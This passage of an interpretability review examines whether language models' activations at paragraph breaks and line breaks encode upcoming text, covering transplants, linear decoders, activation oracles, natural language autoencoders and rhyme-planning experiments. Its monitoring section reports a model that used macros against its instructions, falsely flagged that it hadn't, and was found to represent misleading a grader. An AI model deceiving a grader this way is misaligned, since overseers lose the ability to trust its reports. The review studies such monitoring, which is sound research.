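Over twenty pairs of topics, the mean similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The rise at the break is far too large to be due to chance. If the published spreads of 0.08 and 0.15 are standard deviations across pairs, it is about nine standard errors.

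The break is therefore the first token whose transplant reliably produces the second topic. Later tokens do it better, as expected, since the model has by then begun writing about the topic. A token transplanted from just after the word "Mayan" can carry information from that word as well as anything the break contained.

The figure before the break is low even though the prompt had named both topics, so every token of the first paragraph could have attended to the second topic. Pochinkov and colleagues take this as moderate evidence that Gemma 2 9B is "relatively myopic" and mostly represents the paragraph it is writing. If so, anyone monitoring a model this way would learn a paragraph's topic only as the paragraph starts.

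However, a transplant mainly shows what the model would write next from a given position. If the transplanted token comes from the middle of a sentence about dusting shelves, the model will probably continue with housework, even if the activations also contain information about trucks, the topic of the next paragraph. A transplant could therefore easily miss information that the model stores for later. A linear map from the activations at these earlier tokens to the second paragraph's SONAR vector would be a better test, since it wouldn't depend on what the model writes first.

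### A blank line in the wrong place

The rise at the break might occur because the first paragraph is complete, which could be enough to bring up the next topic, or because of the blank line itself. To separate these causes, Pochinkov and colleagues replaced one token of the original text, up to ten positions before or after the true break, with a double newline. They then ran the model on the altered text and transplanted the activations of the inserted token.

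In the example from the beginning of this report, the first paragraph ends "and leave the floors for last." Replacing the fifth token before the break would cut it off after "and leave". These are the mean similarities to the original second paragraph over a set of such texts:

| Position of the double newline | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Five tokens early | 0.45 |
| True position | 0.62 |
| Five tokens late | 0.31 |

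Ordinary tokens before the break had a similarity of only 0.12. Inserting a blank line there raises it to 0.45, even though the preceding text is the same and the sentence is unfinished. This suggests that the blank line triggers retrieval, with attention heads at that token looking up the next topic in the prompt and copying it into the residual stream. Ordinary tokens after the break had a similarity of 0.65, and inserting a blank line five tokens into the second paragraph lowers it to 0.31. This fits the same explanation, because a token that makes the model move on to the next topic should also make it move on from the second, and the prompt doesn't name a third.

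Pochinkov and colleagues conclude more cautiously that a double newline can bring up the next paragraph in certain cases but not generally. The effect varied a lot with the token they replaced (standard deviation 0.18), so the average of 0.45 probably combines clear successes with clear failures. A blank line in mid-sentence is also unusual, so the model might treat it as a formatting error and continue the sentence, or it might treat the paragraph as finished.

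The two experiments also give different results at the true position. Replacing a double newline with a double newline there changes nothing, so the similarity should match the 0.48 from the previous test, but it is 0.62. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which might come from a different choice of texts or a different way of scoring the 64 continuations. Lowering the early-insertion figure by the same 0.14 would still leave it at 0.31, well above 0.12, so the blank line probably does have an effect of its own, though the size of that effect is much less certain.

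These prompts list the topics in order, so the model can find the next one with little more than a lookup. In an ordinary article without such a list, the model would have to work out what comes next from the title and the text so far, and the blank line might matter less.

### Decoding an outline of the whole document

Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to decode an entire document before Llama 3.2 3B had written any of it. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model summarised each document in an outline of four or five points, and SONAR encoded the outline as one vector. The researchers then trained a linear map of the same design as before to predict this vector from the activations at the newline after the prompt.

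GPT-4o-mini compared the decoded outlines with the originals. In 54% of cases the subject matched at least moderately, and in 24% the details overlapped at least minimally. For single paragraphs, the linear map had reached 76% and 57% on similar scales. (The paper compares the 24% with a figure of 52%, but that is what it reports elsewhere for the transplant.)

The printed examples are repetitive and often strange. An outline about student loans was decoded as a list about school spending in which "Increased Expenditure" appears more than a dozen times. One about *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human species about 3 feet 7 inches tall, was decoded as "Discovery of small-scale dinosaurs". The decoded outline for an article on waterfowl along the Pacific coast was much better, with headings on habitats, populations and conservation.

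Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that the results are weak either because a model this small doesn't plan at the scale of an outline or because a linear map can't extract the plan. They favour the first explanation because of the experiments on neighbouring tokens. But those experiments used a different model and tested tokens at the end of a paragraph rather than at the end of a prompt.

The subject scores suggest a problem with decoding. The title and list of topics in each prompt already gave the subject, and Llama presumably went on to write about it. Yet the map failed to recover even a moderately related subject in almost half the cases. Because the decoder misses so much of what the prompt states, we can't learn much from it about whether Llama had also worked out the details.

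Storing the subject at that newline may be of little use to Llama, since every later token can attend to the title directly. SONAR could also lose information, because an outline is a numbered list of short phrases rather than a sentence. Encoding the original outlines with SONAR and decoding them again would show how much it loses, but the paper doesn't report this upper bound. It instead compares against outlines that Gemma 3 27B wrote after reading the full documents.

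### Range measured in other ways

Two studies from 2026 address the range of planning directly. *Internal Planning in Language Models* avoids training a probe for a particular property. For small models that it trained itself, it compresses all the activations of the text so far, except those of the last layer, into one code from a fixed list. It does the same for the final-layer activation at each later token, which determines the model's next prediction. Counting how often the codes occur together gives an estimate of their mutual information, *I*. The study then divides each value by the largest one in the same experiment:

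nMI(*τ*) = *I*(*τ*) / max *I*

*τ* is the number of tokens between the end of the given text and the later activation. On text from an artificial grammar, nMI fell to about a fifth of its initial value by *τ* = 10. It stayed high on a path-finding task, in which the models received a list of connections and had to write out a route of four or six points with a fixed start and goal. For four-point routes, the early activations shared more information with the second intermediate point than with the first, as if the model had worked backwards from the goal.

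These nMI values can be compared only within one experiment. An nMI of 0.2 could mean a drop from 0.5 bits to 0.1, or from 3 bits to 0.6. The study also did not use ordinary text to test how far ahead the information reaches.

It did find that activations can hold more than one continuation. Each path-finding problem had two correct routes and a decoy. On short routes, the early activations of an ordinarily trained model shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct route it didn't take as with the decoy. On long routes, they shared only 1.45 times as much. If something similar happens at a paragraph break, comparing a decoded paragraph only with the one the model wrote would miss part of what the activations encode.

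Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, studied chain-of-thought reasoning, which a model writes out before its answer. They trained small networks to take the activation at a single token and predict each of the next eight tokens, the final answer, and the total length of the reasoning. They tested a Qwen 2.5 7B model that they had trained on the tasks and an unmodified Qwen 3 32B.

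For the model trained on the tasks, the five most likely predictions included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy generally fell after that. In one task, the model had to decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51, about chance, with one digit left to count, and 0.97 after the last digit. The remaining digit was already in the prompt, so looking one step ahead would have been enough to determine the answer.

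On easier questions, such as those about common knowledge, the early activations contained hints of the answer. But on nearly all tasks these hints were less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning, so Xu and colleagues describe them as a rough impression rather than a plan.

Xu and colleagues tried to predict the total length of a model's reasoning from its first few tokens. Their predictions were mostly poor, but they worked well on two tasks where longer inputs need more steps. *How Much is Left?* (2026), however, reports that models linearly encode how many tokens of their output remain. The two findings may be compatible, because the second study used activations from every position in the output, including those near the end, where the text itself often makes clear that little is left.

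### Why the ranges differ

The studies give very different answers to how far ahead a model looks, but they read different activations and predict different things:

| Study | Activations | What they predict | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pochinkov and colleagues, outlines | The newline after the prompt | An outline of the document | The whole document for the subject, in about half the cases |
| *Internal Planning in Language Models* | All earlier tokens | Compressed activations at later tokens | About ten tokens for a grammar, the whole route for path-finding |
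| Xu and colleagues | One token of the reasoning | Exact tokens and answers | About two tokens, or one step of the reasoning |
| Jung and colleagues | One token at the end of an event | Types of later events | At least four events, but only one with a clear advantage over text |

Much of the difference comes from how precise the prediction has to be. Suppose a model is at the break before a paragraph about monster trucks. It may be almost certain to write about trucks for the next sixty tokens, while the eighth token could be any of hundreds of words. From the same activations, a probe would predict exact tokens only a few tokens ahead, but the subject at least sixty tokens ahead. In ordinary text, the probes in *Where's the Plan?* predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than word frequencies did, but the activations could still contain the subject of the whole paragraph.

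The number of tokens a study reads also matters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* compresses the activations of all earlier tokens together, so its long range doesn't mean any single token holds the information. The paragraph decoders read only one token, so a short range could mean the rest of the information is spread over other tokens.

Results at different distances would be easier to compare if the activations and the decoder stayed fixed and only the distance varied. For instance, the linear map could predict the SONAR vector of the next paragraph, then of the one after it, and so on, alongside a text-only predictor. In their 2024 paper, Pochinkov and colleagues proposed looking at later sections, and their million documents from 2025 already contain the paragraphs needed for this test.

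## Models trained to describe an activation in words

A newer approach trains a language model to take an activation as input and describe it in ordinary language. By contrast, the transplant only lets Llama continue writing, and the linear map only predicts a SONAR vector.

### Answering questions about an activation

In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, the task of answering questions about a model's activations. They trained a model on conversations in which an assistant had instructions to adopt a certain personality, so they knew the right answers to questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?"

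Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended the training to about a million examples and called the resulting models activation oracles. An oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. After the second layer, the method adds the activation *v* to a placeholder's own vector *h*, scaled to the same length:

*h*′ = *h* + |*h*| *v* / |*v*|

This is close to *Patchscopes*-style patching, except that the model is trained to interpret the activations it receives. In some training examples, an oracle must predict the 1 to 20 tokens before or after the activations, so it is trained directly to predict later text.

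That practice may not teach the oracle much about the model under study. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) point out that for text from the web, the preceding text may be enough to predict what follows. An oracle can recover that text from the activation and answer as any reader would. Researchers call this text inversion. According to *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, it explains many of the oracles' apparent successes. The oracles' answers were also often too vague to be wrong, and when pressed for specifics, they confidently made things up.

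### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), describes activations without using questions. Its natural language autoencoder turns an activation into text and then back into an activation, whereas SONAR turns text into a vector and back into text. Chalnev independently developed a closely related method in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*.

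The autoencoder consists of two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* from one layer in place of a token's embedding and writes a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and outputs a vector, AR(*z*). Training minimises the squared error

*L* = average of |*h* − AR(*z*)|²

over many activations and descriptions. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, like the linear map. The verbalizer can't learn that way, because its output consists of sampled words and the error can't flow back through them. It learns by reinforcement instead: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, each earns the reward −|*h* − AR(*z*)|², and training makes the better ones more likely.

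Training was unstable when both copies started out unmodified, and the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so the team gave both a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages cut off at a random point and listed the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to write this list from the activation at the passage's last token, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the list. The descriptions therefore tend to cover the text so far and then suggest how it might continue. A correct suggestion may be the verbalizer's own inference from the preceding text.

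The team measures success as the share of variance explained, which was 30% to 40% after the warm start and 60% to 80% after full training. The linear map's 22% is not comparable, because the map has to predict a paragraph that Llama hasn't yet written, while the autoencoder only has to reproduce the activation that the verbalizer has just read.

### A rhyme at a line break

In the team's best-known example, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers ran the verbalizer on the activation at the newline between the two lines. Its description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit and included possible second lines, such as "He was a hungry rabbit", but not the one Opus wrote. It also quoted a line about a white jacket that isn't in the prompt.

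"Rabbit" is an easy guess after "carrot" and "grab it", so the description alone is weak evidence that Opus had settled on the rhyme. The researchers tested this by editing the description:

1. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. They ran the reconstructor on both versions and subtracted the results, Δ = AR(*z*, edited) − AR(*z*, original). Both versions contain the white jacket, so most of its effect should cancel.
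3. They added this difference to the activation at the newline, with a strength *α*:

*h* → *h* + *α* |*h*| Δ / |Δ|

At strengths of 0.5 and above, Opus stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited description did not change Opus's rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder for the layer where earlier research had found that the model plans the rhyme.

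Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that adding a "mouse" direction might just make the word "mouse" more likely anywhere. In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, a user asked for an odd number while the system prompt offered a reward for even ones, and Opus usually gave an even number. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference. Odd numbers became much more common, although the edit added nothing about which number to give. But the behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public interface.

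The couplet experiment concerns one rhyme word after a single newline. Few words fit the rhyme, whereas the content of an ordinary paragraph has no such constraint. *Where's the Plan?* used general text as a negative control for its rhyme probes and concluded that representations of this kind are specific to the task.

### True themes and invented details

The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 is more reliable on themes than on details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of the autoencoder's claims about themes fit the text, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. For example, the autoencoder described a passage about Korean historical records by naming a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. These figures cover only claims about the text so far, so claims about what comes next could be more or less accurate.

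A description can be false even when the reconstruction error is low. In the same post, the researchers gave an autoencoder for the open model Qwen 2.5 7B a warm start on deliberately false analyses, then trained it. It explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal one, even though more than 99% of its claims were false. Even in the normal version, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

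One likely reason is that the reconstructor relies mostly on the last part of the description, which covers the final token. An autoencoder whose warm start used only that part still explained 67% of the variance. This could be a particular problem at a paragraph break, where the final token is always the same blank line. A description of the blank line and the document's style might reconstruct the activation fairly well without naming the next subject.

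In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rewarded true statements about the text and penalised false ones. Doing this for the last 50 training steps made the claims in the descriptions more accurate, but doing it throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges.

Text inversion can't fully explain what verbalizers write. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used three copies of a model, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word. When the copies processed the same text, the same verbalizer gave a different answer for each copy. But the secret words came from the fine-tuning, so the comparison with a text-only predictor is still necessary for a single unmodified model.

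### Tests on text the model has yet to write

Nobody appears to have published a test of oracles or autoencoders at paragraph breaks. The nearest result comes from early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such transcripts, one each for Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, descriptions of its activations mentioned the right language well before Opus wrote in it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. This suggests that a verbalizer can detect a property of the whole upcoming response that is far from obvious in the prompt. But Opus switched languages in all five transcripts, so we don't know how often the descriptions would mention a foreign language when no switch follows.

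Bauer and colleagues trained an oracle on questions about later text. A language model split a written chain of reasoning in two and wrote questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the text of the first. Training on these questions improved the oracle more than any other change they made. They also tested the original oracle on explaining why a model was about to revise its reasoning. It scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the final activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. The model under study, given the full text and asked the same question, did about as well as the oracle with 20 activations. Information about a coming paragraph may also be spread across many activations.

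In a single run, Bauer and colleagues also trained a model on the preceding text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They don't regard this as strong evidence, but they note that if the result held on all tasks, oracles would be no more useful than text for monitoring. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran a larger test of predicting whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders all failed to improve on predictions from the transcript alone. This result may not carry over to predicting the next paragraph, which is a different task.

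A direct test would be easy to run with the autoencoders that the website Neuronpedia offers for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders*). Gemma 3 encodes the full stop and the blank line as separate tokens, so a researcher could compare the descriptions at each. At the default limit of 120 requests an hour, describing one token at each of 1,000 breaks would take a little over eight hours. A judge could then compare the descriptions with the paragraphs that followed, and with guesses by a language model that had read only the preceding text.

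### Comparison with the ParaScope decoders

| | Transplant | Linear map to SONAR | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | None | One matrix, on 100,000 paragraphs | Two language models, in two stages |
| Activations | Every layer | The last 12 of 28 layers | One layer |
| Success | The text resembles the next paragraph | The vector is close to the next paragraph's | The description allows an accurate reconstruction of the activation |
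| Typical error | A fluent paragraph on the wrong subject | The right subject with vague or repetitive content | The right theme with invented specifics |

Training an autoencoder takes far more compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

The methods also have different criteria for success. For the ParaScope decoders, anything that doesn't match the next paragraph is an error. Training rewards an autoencoder for describing whatever is in the activation, including the paragraph that has just ended. Someone using it at a break would have to separate statements about earlier text from statements about upcoming text. But it could reveal something that the model represents but never writes, which a decoder isn't rewarded for reporting because it is trained to predict the written text.

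### Monitoring a model before it writes

Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that their methods could lead to tools for monitoring a model before it writes and for understanding its original intentions. Their results limit how useful the monitoring would be. In Gemma 2 9B, transplants barely revealed the next topic before the break, so a monitor would get at most one paragraph's warning. Both decoders also usually recover too little detail to judge whether a paragraph is harmful. For example, a paragraph on how banks detect fraud has much the same subject as one on how to commit it.

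It is simpler for the operator to check the finished paragraph before anyone sees it, which adds a short delay. If a forecast is enough, regeneration gives a much better one than either decoder and needs no training. An autoencoder's description can run to 500 tokens, longer than many paragraphs, so writing the paragraph itself would often take less compute.

The linear map takes much less computation to run. It has 75 million weights and needs roughly a fortieth of the computation that Llama 3.2 3B uses for one token. It could serve as a first filter that selects paragraphs for a slower check. It would be worth using only if it beat a classifier that reads the text so far, and in the story experiment by Jung and colleagues, the advantage over using the text was modest.

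Reading activations seems more useful for information that a model leaves out of its output. In one training run, Claude Mythos Preview used macros against its instructions and added a flag claiming that it hadn't. Descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, although its output never mentioned this. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a test in which an automated investigator tried to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. Without access to the training data, the investigator succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder and in less than 3% without one. The same page says that autoencoders are too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training.

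Two of the usual ways to reduce the compute autoencoders need or make them more reliable may not work well at a paragraph break. Bazzani and Mossing reduced compute by averaging activations over many tokens, but this made it harder to recover information concentrated at one position, and information about the next topic may be concentrated at the break. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues place more trust in claims that recur at neighbouring tokens. But a correct claim about the next topic might not recur before the break, and after the break the model has already started writing the next paragraph.

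Sampling several answers from the same activation avoids the second problem. On a test with secret words, Bauer and colleagues took ten answers from an oracle and accepted a word only if at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but enough answers agreed in only 19.4% of cases.

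## Whether the model uses what can be decoded

Suppose a decoder extracts "monster trucks" from the activations at a paragraph break, and the next paragraph is about monster trucks. The activations at the break contain the subject, but the model may have taken it from somewhere else when it wrote the paragraph. The model uses the decoded information only if its later computation depends on it.

The transplant seems to show both that the next paragraph's subject can be decoded from the activations and that the model can use it, because the model itself decodes the subject and then writes about trucks. But in the original text, the model can also take the subject from the prompt, so it may not rely on those activations there.

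| | Transplant into an empty context | Original text |
|---|---|---|
| What a later token can attend to | The beginning-of-text token, the break, the new paragraph so far | The prompt, the first paragraph, the break, the new paragraph so far |
| Where it can find the subject | The break, or words already in the new paragraph | The prompt, the break, or words already in the new paragraph |
| What happens if the break holds a different subject | The model tends to write about that subject | Unknown |

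Whether the model uses the decoded information matters for explaining why it wrote what it did, or for changing the next paragraph by editing the activations. It hardly matters for forecasting, since information the model doesn't use can still predict the next paragraph. Pochinkov and colleagues leave open how far the signals they decode are causal.

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, separates three claims about such signals: that the activations contain information about a possible future, that the network obtained this information by working through that future, and that the information contributes to what the model does. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the others, and the paragraph decoders provide evidence only for the first.

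As with the paragraph decoders, a probe's failure to find information does little to show that the information is absent. In one experiment, Sion used a probe to try to identify paths that a model could have chosen in a symbolic environment but didn't. The probe got both members of a matched pair right 2% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used the text and the model's actual choice. Sion does not conclude that the model lacked the information.

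### Explicit and implicit steering

In the earlier post on the project, Pochinkov distinguishes two ways a model could produce a predictable paragraph. In explicit steering, the model represents what some later state of the text should look like and keeps moving toward that state when something disturbs it. In implicit steering, the model has no such representation and follows well-learned rules for getting from the current state to the next. Its output is still predictable, but a disturbance may lead it to produce different text.

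Suppose that someone inserts a sentence about the price of coffee into a paragraph on migraine treatment. A model that steers explicitly should return to treatment, while one that steers implicitly might go on about coffee. (It might also return to treatment just because the title still mentions migraines, so a proper test would have to rule that out.)

Pochinkov concludes that the evidence for explicit planning in Llama 3.2 3B is weak and the evidence for implicit steering, meaning that the model has information about what might come next, is relatively strong. The other results fit this view. Outlines of whole documents were hard to decode, and in Gemma 2 9B the next topic was barely detectable before the break.

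However, none of the experiments disturbed a model in the way the definition requires. The closest case is the 2024 example in which transplanted texts opened with a disclaimer, and two of them still got to the topic of renewable energy about twenty words later. That looks a little like explicit steering, but it is one selected example. I would treat the verdict as a reasonable default assumption for small models, not as something that has been tested.

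### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen argue that decoding what a model will write next is not enough to show that the model is planning. A model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict many tokens ahead, but it only has to add two each time. Llama's formulaic articles may be a milder case of this, since a section on treatment often follows one on causes.

They propose that a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

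- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later, beyond the next token.
- **Backward planning:** it also causes the model to write the words in between so that they lead up to the goal.

In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin at the word "Texas". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" later, the forward condition is satisfied. But the model would probably write "is" even without that representation, in which case the representation did not influence the text leading up to "Austin".

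Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test uses the choice between "a" and "an". Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an", because "accountant" starts with a vowel. They tested five Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a". The 14-billion model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, and the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters fell in between.

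They used transcoders, auxiliary networks that approximate each MLP with a small number of active features. The models had active features for "accountant" before the article. Switching such features off made correct uses of "an" less likely, and multiplying their activations by five made "an" more likely where the model had failed to use it. Both interventions had almost no effect on "a", the more common article, which a model can get right by default.

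The "accountant" features raised the probability of "an" mostly through intermediate features that promote one article or the other. When Hanna and Ameisen froze all features except the "accountant" ones, the effect became much weaker, so most of it was not a direct effect of the two words often occurring together. This is good evidence of planning, although only over two words.

Rhyming couplets require a longer plan. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of them correctly. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme and added features for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, so these features help determine the rhyme.

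The words before the rhyme did not seem to prepare for it. Hanna and Ameisen took the original second line and the one written under steering, removed the last word of each, and had the steered model finish both. It was equally likely to end either line with the new rhyme. They conclude that Qwen 3 models plan forward in couplets but show no strong sign of planning backward. In a minority of couplets, the larger models had features for a specific word shortly before that word was due. Steering with these features in simple stories sometimes produced a fitting phrase, such as "in the night", and did so more often in larger models.

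### Could a paragraph's topic meet both conditions?

A topic can count as a planned concept, so the forward condition is fairly easy to apply. The topic would meet this condition if changing the break's activations in the original context reliably changed what the paragraph was about several sentences later.

The backward condition is harder to apply because most paragraphs in these experiments name their topic immediately. A paragraph that opens with "Monster trucks are", for example, has no words between the break and the topic that could lead up to it.

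The condition makes sense only for content that appears later in the paragraph. Suppose a paragraph opens, "Few machines draw a crowd so reliably. They are louder than a jet, and their tyres are taller than most of the spectators' children," and the model names monster trucks only in the next sentence. The opening has to suit trucks rather than an unrelated topic such as kidney disease. A researcher could change the topic stored at the break and see whether the opening changed to suit the new one. The disclaimer before "renewable energy" would fail this test because it could introduce almost any topic.

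A paragraph could also build up to its last sentence, for example a recommendation that the earlier sentences justify. The decoders provide little evidence about such cases, because the linear map recovers a general subject and few details, and the subject doesn't constrain the order of a paragraph's points.

### The newline after a line of verse

Couplets are the closest parallel to the paragraph experiments, because a newline separates the two lines and the rhyme comes several words later. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested whether the rhyme can be decoded at that newline and whether the model uses that information there. They studied Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

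To test decoding, they had each model complete 1,200 couplets and trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at one position. The rhyming word came about eight tokens after the newline on average. In the largest model of each family, probes predicted it far better from the newline than from the first word of the second line. This gap grew with model size, most clearly in Gemma 3, where it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In the smaller Qwen and Llama models, the gap was not distinguishable from zero.

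In ordinary text, probes of this kind did no better than word frequencies at predicting eight tokens ahead. So it is the need for a rhyme that makes a word decodable that far in advance.

The probes may succeed simply because the newline can attend to the last word of the first line, which is enough to guess the rhyme. To test whether the model uses what the probes decode, Ma and Rui used activation patching, which replaces an activation during a run and leaves the rest of the context in place. One prompt has a line ending in "fright", and another has the same line ending in "fear". They copied activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, either at the last word or at the newline, and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". One successful completion was "and hoped that someone would appear".

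These are the results when they patched every layer at once:

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Qwen 3, 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma depends much on the newline. In roughly the first 30 of its 62 layers, patching a single layer at the last word redirects the rhyme. After that, the effect of patching the last word drops sharply and the effect of patching the newline rises, peaking at 0.63 at layer 33 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.78). The interval is wide because there were only five pairs of prompts.

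Ma and Rui traced most of this handoff to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. At the newline, three of them give at least 95% of their attention to the rhyme word. Patching only what the five heads carry from that word to the newline redirected 57% of the rhymes, about nine tenths of the peak effect.

In the other large models, the rhyme could be decoded from the activations at the newline, but changing those activations had almost no effect. If the same is true of paragraphs, a decoder could accurately read information about the next paragraph that the model doesn't use when writing it.

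### Planning from one billion parameters

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach a conclusion that sounds quite different, describing implicit planning as universal in the 23 open models they tested, from 1 billion parameters up.

Their method is steering rather than patching. For two groups of lines, such as those that end in "-ick" and those that end in "-ain", they average the activations at one position and take the difference:

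*s* = 1.5 × (mean for the target rhyme − mean for the original rhyme)

They add *s* to the activation at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it, and check whether the second line ends with the target rhyme. In nearly every model, steering at the last word produced the target rhyme about as often as the unsteered model rhymed correctly.

They also measured whether the second line leads up to its rhyme. For "And stood for years, enduring every trick", they removed the first line and the word "trick", then let the model finish the line. If the model still tends to end it with an "-ick" word, the line itself must make that ending more likely. All the models did this more often than chance. Lines written under steering made the new rhyme more likely by about as much, so the link between the subjects of the two lines probably doesn't explain the result.

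The two studies agree on most of the facts. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui, who didn't test Gemma 2, found that steering works at the last word in most models and at the newline only in Gemma 3 27B.

They differ over how to interpret steering at the last word. I find Ma and Rui's reading more cautious. The model has to rhyme with that word, so changing its activations is much like changing the prompt. A model that chose its rhyme only at the end of the next line, by attending to that word, would respond to the steering in the same way. The evidence for planning in small models therefore comes mainly from the finished lines, which do favour their rhymes.

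That evidence seems to conflict with Hanna and Ameisen's result on backward planning, but their test was probably less sensitive. They kept the steering on while the model chose the last word, so the steering could supply the rhyme regardless of the words before it. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the words of the second line could suggest a rhyme. But their measure could also pick up planning over just a word or two, as in "in the night". In Gemma 2 9B, the two attention heads that carried most of the rhyme information affected predictions mainly towards the end of the line.

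Maar and colleagues also blocked attention in Gemma 3 27B. The model could no longer rhyme well when later tokens could attend to neither the last word nor the newline. It still rhymed well when they could attend to either one, although its lines led up to their rhymes best when they could attend to both. Ma and Rui worry that, in their own result, the newline might influence the rhyme only when new information is artificially inserted there. The blocking experiment partly answers this worry, because the model could still find the rhyme at the newline when attention to the word was blocked and nothing was inserted.

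The paragraph experiments used two models that may treat newlines differently, so success with one is poor evidence about the other. The 2024 transplants used Gemma 2 9B, one of the few models that seem to use a newline in this way. The 2025 decoders used Llama 3.2 3B, and when Ma and Rui tested a Llama 3 model of that size, patching the newline never redirected the rhyme. This doesn't show that Llama ignores its paragraph breaks, because their test involved rhymes rather than topics.

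### How far a change at the newline carries

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, examined smaller models, including Gemma 2 2B, and found that a change at the newline can have a strong but short-lived effect. In one setup, steering the newline towards a particular word made that word the first of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but the effect did not carry through to the rhyme at the end of the line.

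Jacopin then patched the newline's activations at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, using pairs of poems that were identical up to the newline except for one rhyme word. If the poems had differed in other ways, the patch might have changed the next line only by bringing in a different context. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The activations at the two newlines did differ, so they contained some information about the rhyme word, but this had no clear effect on the rhyme six words later.

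So the transplant's first-word problem remains even with the context in place, and a patch at a break could change a paragraph just by changing how it opens.

Jung and colleagues tried to steer stories, a larger scale than single words. Their probe predicted whether the next event would change a relationship between characters, and they added the probe's direction to the activations or subtracted it. In OLMo 3.1 32B, adding it at the second-highest strength raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. In Gemma 4 31B, whose activations had given the best predictions, both directions lowered the share at high strengths, and the text often broke down. Jung and colleagues note that they kept steering at every token, so the results don't show that the activations at the end of one event determine the next.

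Models also differ in how much they depend on punctuation. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, trained three models to answer short logic questions and then set selected activations to zero. In GPT-2, the full stops and question marks were necessary and sufficient for good answers in five of twelve layers. This was true of one layer in DeepSeek and none in Gemma. Part of the effect may arise because the question mark ends the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer. Still, a test at paragraph breaks should include several model families.

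### The missing experiment on paragraphs

The couplet studies supply nearly everything that a test of paragraph breaks would need, but the test itself seems to be missing from the literature. It could run as follows:

1. Write two prompts that differ only in the second topic, for example cleaning a house and then monster trucks, or cleaning a house and then kidney disease. Use the same first paragraph for both.
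2. Give the second paragraph a fixed, neutral opening, such as "It is important to note that", so that its first words can't reveal the topic.
3. Copy the break's activations from the kidney run into the truck run at every layer. Leave the prompt and the first paragraph in place, and let the model write on.
4. In separate runs without the patch, block attention from all tokens after the break to the break itself, to everything before it, or to both. The block has to cover the fixed opening too, or those tokens could pass the topic on.

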